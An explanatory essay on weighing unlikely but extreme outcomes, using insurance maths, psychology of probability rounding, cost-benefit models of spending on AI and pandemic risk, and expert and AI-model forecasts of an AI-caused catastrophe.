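# Why unlikely but extreme outcomes should weigh heavily in decisions, and how to judge them soundly

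## Why "unlikely" does not settle what to do

In decision theory, the weight an outcome deserves depends on both how probable it is and how good or bad it would be. An unlikely outcome can therefore matter more to a choice than a likely one if it is extreme enough. People rely on this principle when they insure a house, as do engineers when they build a sea wall for a storm that may not come in their lifetimes. It is also one of the main arguments for acting now against a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, and people who think such a catastrophe will probably not happen can still accept it.

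The principle separates the question of how strongly to believe that a disaster will happen from the question of what to do given that belief. People tend to treat these as one question in ordinary speech. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a probability, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. A credence alone does not settle what to do, because that also depends on what is at stake and how burdensome a precaution would be.

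Hardly anyone disputes this for house fires. People begin to disagree when there are no records for estimating the probability, when the whole human species is at stake, or when the probability approaches zero.

### A house fire in numbers

Between 2014 and 2018, about one in every 350 insured American homes had fire or lightning damage each year (0.28 claims per 100 homes), and the average claim was $79,785, according to Stacker. A homeowner who has no reason to think her house safer or more dangerous than the rest can put the probability that it will have such damage this year at 0.28%. She is more than 99% sure that it won't, but she very likely has insurance anyway. About 88% of American homeowners do, according to an industry estimate in PropertyCasualty360 (2024).

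To find the expected value of going without insurance, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. If every fire cost the average amount, the sum would be:

0.9972 × $0 + 0.0028 × (−$79,785) ≈ −$223

The expected loss of $223 a year is an average over many houses, not the amount any one household loses. An insurer with a million such customers can plan on paying out about $223 million a year. It also has to pay staff and make a profit, so it charges each customer more than $223. Measured in dollars alone, then, renewing the policy is a bad bet for the homeowner.

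In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli (1954) explained why the bet can still be sensible. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, but the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Since both are right, the worth of a gamble cannot depend on the money alone. Bernoulli measured it instead by utility, a number for how good an outcome is to the person who gets it. He proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth someone already has, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. On this view, a sensible person picks the option with the highest expected utility.

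Suppose the homeowner has $100,000 in all, so that an average fire would leave her with $20,215. On Bernoulli's formula, the risk of fire lowers her expected utility by:

0.0028 × ln(100,000 / 20,215) ≈ 0.0045

A certain loss of $447 would lower it by the same amount, so she should pay up to $447 for cover that returns $223 on average. If she had a million dollars, the most she should pay would be about $233, and an ordinary premium might well be a waste of money. Bernoulli worked through a similar case, in which a St Petersburg merchant had a cargo worth 10,000 rubles at sea on a route where five ships in a hundred sank. Insurance cost 800 rubles, and the expected loss was 500. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy the policy if his other wealth came to less than about 5,043 rubles, and that anyone with more than about 14,243 could sensibly sell it to him. The Basel economist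 Yvan Lengwiler traces the theory of risk aversion, and the demand for insurance, to this combination of expected value with a utility that rises more and more slowly as wealth grows.

Treating every fire as an average fire ignores how much losses vary, from a scorched kitchen to a house burned to the ground. In a given year, a household will almost certainly lose nothing to fire. A small fire is unlikely, and a total loss is much less likely still. The extreme, improbable end of a probability distribution, here the total losses, is called its tail. The tail matters more than its share of the expected dollar loss suggests. For the household with $100,000, losing $90,000 takes away almost four times as much utility as losing $45,000, so the larger loss deserves about as much attention even if it is only a quarter as likely.

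### Rounding down to zero

Buying home insurance may make people's reasoning about unlikely events look better than it is, since many American mortgage lenders require it. Where nobody requires a precaution, people often treat "probably not" as "no". MichaelDickens (2025) names this mistake in the title of a short post, *Don't treat probabilities less than 0.5 as if they're 0*. One of his examples is a person who has found some argument that AI is not dangerous and concludes that nobody needs to work on making it safe. Dickens asks how confident that person is, and suggests that the remaining doubt may be nearer 30% than 1%. He adds that almost everyone who works on AI safety puts the chance of AI killing everyone below one half, though this is his impression and not a survey result. *When is evidence "sufficient"?* (Travis M., 2025) finds the same fault in the popular maxim that one should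 believe only what one has sufficient evidence for, because the maxim allows nothing between believing and not believing. A hypothesis can be probably false and still be "probable enough" to deserve attention, as the essay *Bayesianism for humans* puts it.

Psychologists have observed this kind of rounding. In *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, Johnson and Hill (2017) gave online participants short stories about the economy. In one, a foreign government would probably raise public spending but might cut it. One version said American share prices were unlikely to rise whatever the government did, and another said they were likely to rise if it cut spending. Because a cut was possible, participants should have given a rise a higher chance in the second version. Across the stories about the whole market, the average estimate was 28.8% in the first version and 30.3% in the second,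 a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But when asked directly, the same participants put the probability of the likelier event at only about 83%, which implied an estimate of 37.6% for the second version.

Johnson and Hill then told participants the odds, 70% against 30%, and asked how far the market would move. Participants predicted a rise of 0.33% when the less likely policy would have no effect on shares and 0.37% when it would raise them. Giving the 30% its proper weight would have produced 1.75%. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports the same pattern across eight studies. People accepted that the less plausible hypothesis had some probability, then ignored it when they made predictions. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of simulating several possible worlds at once.

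These experiments asked for predictions about things such as share prices, and participants had nothing to protect. Johnson and Hill cite earlier work in which people did attend to less likely possibilities when these were threatening. So the results are good evidence that people have the habit, but weaker evidence that they follow it when responding to danger.

Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) describes a survey about cryonics, the freezing of the brain after death in the hope that some later civilisation can revive it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked regular users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had signed up for cryonics, how likely it was to work. He also asked a control group with no interest in the procedure. The regulars said 12% and the control group said 15%. Both figures may be far too high, as Alexander grants, and people may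 have reasons for refusing cryonics unrelated to its chances. But optimism cannot explain who signed up. By his reading, the control group took any chance under 50% as a reason not to bother, while the regulars weighed a 12% chance of a second life against the price of being frozen.

### The coronavirus in early 2020

Alexander told the story of the survey to explain a much larger failure. In the first weeks of 2020, several American news outlets played down the new coronavirus and mocked people who worried about it. Vox asked in a tweet whether it would become a deadly pandemic and answered "No." Alexander thinks the usual charge, that journalists and the experts they relied on predicted badly, lets them off too lightly, because the prediction was hard and the best forecasters missed it too. The American stock market reached a record high on 12 February. On 20 February the superforecasters,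 whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had picked for their exceptional records, gave a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, which it did.

Alexander blames the step from "probably not" to "no need to prepare". With Wuhan already under lockdown, a journalist who thought a disaster unlikely might have put the chance at 10% if pressed for a number. That 10% should then have been the story, because it meant a one in ten chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people and wreck the world economy. If such a pandemic would kill 300,000 people, a 10% chance of it means 30,000 expected deaths, not counting the economic damage. A writer at UnHerd, looking back at his own coverage, compared it to Russian roulette, which nobody would play just because the chance of coming out unharmed is 83%.

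Some people did reason this way. On 6 February the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that the virus would probably not become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and she advised readers to buy essential supplies. Her advice was right even though her prediction was wrong. The same demand for proof can lead people to disregard even a probability well above one half, as happened with face masks. Health authorities had no conclusive trials and advised the public against masks. Alexander puts the chance that masks worked at perhaps 80%, and trying one required only a piece of cloth.

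The example has weaknesses. The disaster happened, and hindsight makes any precaution look wise. The 10% is Alexander's assumption about what a journalist might have believed. The one forecast he cites from that month was 3%, and it concerned case numbers, not deaths or economic ruin. Anyone who prepares for every 10% danger will prepare for about nine that never arrive for each one that does, so the burden of preparing has to be small enough to justify the false alarms. Storing food easily meets that standard. Alexander says that quarantines and social distancing would have met it too, at 10 or 20%, but he does not do the calculation.

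Alexander does consider a false alarm. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned about Ebola and quoted an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year. About 30,000 people caught it. Alexander does not count this against her, since her point was that the epidemic might become terrible, and he praises her for raising the alarm again in 2020. That seems fair, but it means we cannot judge from a single outcome whether a warning was prudent or alarmist. We need a long run of warnings to check whether about one in ten of the dangers that someone puts at 10% happen, as they should.

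### Gowers's sum

The simplest case for work on AI risk uses the same multiplication. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of human extinction from AI by 0.1%, the effort would surely be worthwhile, since "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million." He wrote this after Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow mathematician who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman set up an institute and asked Gowers to join its advisory panel. Gowers writes that he agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

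The sum is the world's population, a little over eight billion, times one thousandth. It is correct only if the 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, as in a fall from 5% to 4.9%. Cutting a 5% risk by one thousandth of its size would save only about 400,000 expected lives. The sum is the same whatever the initial risk, provided that it was at least 0.1%. Going from 30% to 29.9% saves as many expected lives as going from 1% to 0.9%. Gowers can therefore use the sum while remaining unsure about the risk itself, on which published estimates differ enormously.

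The sum rests on assumptions that a homeowner with a fire policy hardly needs to think about:

- The reduction is achievable. An insurance contract obliges the insurer to pay, but nobody has shown that a group of mathematicians can lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a point. If they have one chance in a hundred of managing it, and otherwise change nothing, the eight million becomes eighty thousand. Tsimerman himself expects an international treaty to slow AI development to do far more.
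- Lives add up. The sum treats one chance in a thousand of saving eight billion people as equal in value to saving eight million for certain. Bernoulli denied that twice the money is twice as good. Many people would say that lives are different and that each counts the same. Others would say that extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths, because it also rules out everyone who might have lived later. Once those later people enter the sum the stakes become astronomical, and even a minute probability can seem to outweigh everything else.
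- The probability means something. An insurer's figure comes from counting, and there is plenty to count: the U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics* give an estimate of 343,000 residential building fires for 2024 alone. Nobody can count past human extinctions. A credence about AI is a judgement, and a tenth of a point is a finer difference than anyone can measure. People will give a number when a survey asks for one, but it may not be a number they would act on. On the other hand, declining to name a probability does not get anyone out of the choice, because doing nothing is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the risk is low or there is little to be done about it.

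Someone can raise any of these objections to particular terms in the sum and still accept the method. Other doubts are about the method itself. In September 2026 the mathematician Ben Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians in the society had written to its president about this risk. He remarked that people often respond to public discussion of the subject by asking "haven't we heard this before?" or by suspecting that AI companies are behind the hype, and he answered that mathematicians could see the speed of development for themselves. Much of this resistance rests on the view that a danger should not affect what we do if it does not feel real or if only odd people believe in it, whatever the multiplication gives.

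## What it is worth paying to reduce a small risk of catastrophe

Gowers's calculation counts eight million expected lives but leaves out what people would give up to protect them. He could leave that out because a few mathematicians changing careers is a small sacrifice for so many lives. A government has to count both when it decides how much money to spend on a danger, or whether to slow down a technology that might also save lives.

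### The break-even rule

Suppose that a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk, so that the probability falls to p(1 − r). Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, you pay C for certain and still face an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. The precaution is the better choice when:

C + p(1 − r)L < pL, or more simply C < p × r × L

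Dividing both sides by r × L gives the rule in terms of the probability:

p > C / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. To use the rule, you need to know only whether p is above it.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give figures for a real case: American spending to prevent pandemics about as damaging as Covid-19. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. They propose a programme of vaccine research, protective equipment and monitoring for new pathogens, at a cost of less than $32 billion a year, and think it would easily remove a fifth of the risk. At the full $32 billion, the break-even probability is:

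$32 billion / (0.2 × $16 trillion) = 1% a year

Pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of about 1% a year, so the programme roughly pays for itself. The result depends heavily on r, the share of the risk that the programme removes. A programme that removed half the risk would be worthwhile at any annual probability above 0.4%, but one that removed only a tenth would need a probability above 2%, about twice the historical rate.

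The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this kind of analysis to regulators who can put upper and lower bounds on a danger but cannot say where between them it falls. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it because even the lowest benefit in that range exceeds the cost.

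Like the homeowner's sum in dollars, the rule ignores risk aversion, which would lower the break-even probability for a ruinous loss.

### The price of a 1% risk of death

Applying the rule to human extinction requires a value for L. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which American government agencies already use and which is about $10 million. They estimate it from how people trade money against small risks, such as the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

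At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. American GDP is only about $85,000 a person each year. But the $100,000 is a lifetime total, and if the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, people can spread the payment over those years. Jones therefore arrives at spending of about 5% of GDP a year, if the money is effective enough. He counts only what people alive now would pay to protect their own lives, and leaves out the value of future generations.

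The $10 million figure may not apply well to a risk this large, because people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a one in 100 risk. The $100,000 is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

Jones compares spending to reduce AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so he suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, while 4% of GDP is only about $3,400 per person.

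As Jones acknowledges, hardly anyone thinks that 4% was exactly the right amount. The pandemic was also short, and it was already killing people when the public decided to stay at home. The comparison is good evidence that a rich country will make large sacrifices to avoid a small risk of death, but weaker evidence about how much it should spend on untested methods to avoid a danger nobody has yet seen.

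### How much the money would achieve

Jones then builds a model to allow for how well the spending works. People divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk for a number of years, after which they face a single chance of extinction. If they spend a share x of their income each year, the chance is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. Jones sets α by asking what fraction of the removable risk a whole year's GDP would eliminate, and he calls this fraction ξ. His main assumptions are:

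| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value of future generations | None | None |

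In the baseline, then, spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. People should spend something if the first dollar brings more than a dollar's worth of expected life. Jones approximates this condition as:

ξ × T × WTP > 1

WTP, the willingness to pay, is the value of eliminating all of the removable risk. A typical 40-year-old will have about 30 years left when the risk arrives, and Jones values those years, with some discounting, at 120 times annual consumption. Multiplying by the removable risk of 0.5% gives 0.6, or 60% of a year's GDP. The left-hand side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. In Jones's full model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%.

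He also ran ten million simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. One per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). When Jones gave some weight to a future population as large as today's, the average rose to 18.4%.

The best amount to spend was zero in 33.1% of the original runs. This happens when the risk is small or money can do little to reduce it. The left-hand side of the condition falls from 3 to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or to 0.6 if money can remove only 10% of the risk instead of 50%. The share of runs that favour spending depends on the ranges Jones chose, and he had no data to estimate φ or ξ from.

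The recommended amounts also seem to fail the break-even rule. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 a person. Each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in Jones's draft of March 2025, which he carried over into his slides that August. The formulas compare the full value of the lower risk with one year of spending, although the spending continues for ten. Counting all ten years of spending removes T from the condition, so the baseline gives 0.3 instead of 3, and the best amount to spend becomes zero.

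With that change and Jones's other baseline values, spending money is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. Many AI researchers would put it higher than that. In the survey he cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was asked. But the model no longer supports his claim that a 1% risk justifies spending very large sums.

The published chapter's abstract keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. A simpler calculation gives the reduction in risk needed to justify spending that much. One per cent of GDP for ten years comes to about $3 trillion, or about $8,500 a person, which is worth paying if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points.

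### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley think that the risk can be cut by a tenth of a percentage point for much less. They asked whether the United States should spend more on preventing catastrophes, judged by the standards it already applies to roads and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than the 10% of the world's population used in forecasting studies.

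They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Combining the three gives about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, they put the average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

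They then propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes the pandemic programme, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. They expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 of a percentage point, and they value this reduction as follows:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 of a percentage point. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 expected lives.
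2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit may not come until the end of the decade. Discounting it by 7% a year, the highest rate in the government's guidance, leaves $646 billion.

The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test, and it would still pass if it lowered the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions very cautious. They think a reduction of half a percentage point is more realistic. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. These calculations leave out everyone who lives in another country. On the cautious assumptions, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the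 risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but several countries could sensibly share the cost.

The weak point is the 0.1 figure. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, since it means removing only about a twentieth of the risk they started with. But it is still a judgement, and they do not estimate each measure's contribution separately.

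Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemise, about $300 billion goes towards preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance. On their cautious figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by only about 1.5 in 100,000.

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is especially important, but they advise against using it to set government policy. A government that treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelming would have to make today's citizens pay almost any price for a tiny reduction in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could restart civilisation. Voters would not put up with this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem by limiting spending to what people now alive would pay for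 their own safety, and Shulman and Thornley argue that it would still reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would.

### What faster growth is worth

The discussion so far has been about spending money to reduce the risk. A government could also reduce it by slowing or stopping AI, but people would then miss out on whatever AI would have done for them in the meantime. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth.

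In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Jones made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off. It is worth using AI for another year as long as:

δ × v(c) < g

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. If δ is 1% and g is 10%, the expected loss is about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth, so the risk is worth taking. As people grow richer, v(c) rises because extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. They should stop taking the risk once v(c) reaches 10.

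How soon people should stop using AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption tails off. Economists measure this with a number, γ, that is higher for more risk-averse people. With γ = 1, which corresponds to Bernoulli's logarithm, people should keep going for 40 years, until their consumption is 55 times what it was, and accept a one in three chance of extinction along the way. By comparison, American GDP per person doubled over the past 40 years, according to SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%, and with γ = 3, after less than two and a half years, at a risk of 2%. If AI carried a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%, nobody in the model should use it at all, because the expected loss would be 12% from the start.

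Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble at the moment when people adopt the technology. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting for three possible rewards:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
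| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, the benefit a person can get from consumption has an upper limit. With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth is not worth a 10% risk of extinction. Longer life can justify more risk. In the last column, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are equally bad for the person who dies, so preventing cancer deaths can directly offset the risk of a catastrophe. People who would refuse a 5% risk in exchange for wealth should accept a risk of about 25% in exchange for a cure.

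This reasoning treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that the acceptable risk may be lower if they are right. He leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### When waiting costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether to wait before building superintelligent AI. He objects to comparing its development to Russian roulette. He thinks it is more like a risky operation on a patient who will die without it, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

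In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

This limit is far above the 26.5% to 57% that Jones found for 10% growth and half the death rate, mainly because Bostrom assumes a much larger reward and counts 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. He recognises that most people do not value life this way, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

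A patient can also put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls as safety research advances, while people go on dying of other causes. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula puts the best delay at zero for an initial risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and a little over nine years for 50%.

These delays are probably too short, even on Bostrom's terms. The model gives people 40 more years on average by having one person in 40 die each year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. For a short delay, this real rate is a better estimate of how many people would die before superintelligence arrived. At that rate, a one-year pause would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. This still assumes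 that superintelligence would have prevented nearly all those deaths as soon as it arrived, which favors haste.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can speed up once a powerful system exists and researchers can test it directly. The best policy in these models is often to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years before putting it to full use.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn strong criticism. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as a case for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and giving weight to those who might live later would favour more caution. On the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he was examining one element of a complex moral question and would not endorse this standpoint all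 things considered. The paper's most useful contribution may be to show that waiting also harms people, which is true whether or not one accepts his figures.

### Why the worst case does not choose the policy

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) criticised the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which governments should regulate any activity that might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argued that, taken literally, the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Long drug trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but deprive others of drugs that would have saved them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

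Spending on safety can cause deaths, because it leaves people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. The estimates that Sunstein cites range from one death for every $7 million in regulatory costs to one for every $50 million, and one of the more careful estimates is $15 million. At that rate, spending $310 billion a year on AI safety would cause about 20,000 deaths a year. Economists dispute the size of this effect, and Sunstein does not endorse any of the estimates. But anyone who demands precaution against every possible harm would have to take these deaths into account too.

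Sunstein accepts precautions whose benefits outweigh their costs, and he agrees that unlikely catastrophes deserve careful attention. The decision is harder when nobody can put useful bounds on the probabilities. Suppose a technology might do no harm or might wipe out humanity, and its benefits might be worth nothing or $2 trillion. If p could be almost anything, the break-even rule gives no answer. Some people then turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to Lawfare, many writers on regulation hold that this kind of uncertainty can justify a precautionary approach when a new technology creates a serious enough risk of catastrophe.

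The philosopher John Rawls, whose defence of maximin Sunstein discusses, recommended it only under special conditions. One was that people care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. It is hard to believe that people would care so little about a technology that might cure most diseases. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case may be a mistake if it also eliminates "miracles" of this kind, costs too much, or creates new dangers whose probability is just as uncertain. Stopping AI has its own bad worst cases, such as a natural pandemic that more advanced AI could have helped to contain.

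A research programme, a tax on AI chips, a short pause before deployment and a worldwide ban would all be meant to reduce the risk of the same catastrophe, so L is the same for each and the choice between them depends on C and r. Safety research costs so little that it is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only very slightly. A ban would have to reduce the risk much more to make up for the benefits it postponed.

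A badly designed measure could increase the risk. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might do so. It could push development into secret military programmes or towards less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress might be dangerously sudden when it ended. In such cases r is negative, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the argument against the pause.

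## How likely experts and forecasters judge an AI catastrophe to be

To apply the break-even rule to AI, you need a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is. There are no past cases to count, so researchers ask people, and lately AI models, for estimates. The answers range from a small fraction of 1% to 99.99%. They vary partly because the questions differ. Human extinction within ten years, for example, is a different event from a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. But people who answer the same question also disagree widely.

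### Forecasts from an expert panel and from AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, made up of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The 277 experts in an earlier round, *Wave 2* (2025), were computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry or at policy think tanks. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of a global catastrophe caused directly by AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines this as a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

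In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models a similar question. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly process in which each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The first results, in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), are the medians of the forecasts that GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro made on 10 September.

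| Median forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

A 2% chance by 2050 may sound like a reason to relax. Multiplied by the smallest number of deaths that would count, it gives:

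0.02 × 0.10 × 8 billion = 16 million expected deaths

That is about as many people as die worldwide in three months. The figure is a minimum, because a catastrophe that killed half or all of humanity would also meet the definition. The AI models' estimate of 6% gives at least 48 million.

The experts' forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert thinks a catastrophe by 2050 is five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with about 30% in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a disaster would grow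 large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The four AI models disagreed too. For 2050, their forecasts ran from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of people who work on AI is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023, they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and they published the full results in October 2025. They gave random groups of respondents different versions of many questions to see how much the wording mattered. One version, which set no deadline, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

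The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). If you think each respondent is equally likely to be right, the probability to use in an expected value calculation is the mean, which is about three times the median. The mean reflects how far above 5% the most worried researchers are, which the median ignores, but it also gives full weight to people who may have typed 70% without much thought.

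Grace and colleagues report that 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from AI better than humans at every task were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Between 38% and 51% of all respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Wording had a much larger effect elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116, nearly 70 years later. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, and the survey team could not explain the gap. People who answer so inconsistently about dates are unlikely to have precise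 views about extinction.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question, and noted that critics think interest in such scenarios distracts from discrimination and other present harms. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replied that people had misunderstood the survey's method and so underestimated its reliability.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked what one thing worried each researcher most, and did not ask for probabilities. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. The team sees these results as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate,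 and argues that surveys asking for predictions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

The 3% is consistent with the earlier survey's median of 5%. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance thinks it probably won't happen, and may well worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem. Similarly, a homeowner whose biggest worry is her mortgage can still be right to insure against fire. Answers to the open question are good evidence of what researchers worry about, but provide little evidence of how likely they think the worst outcome is.

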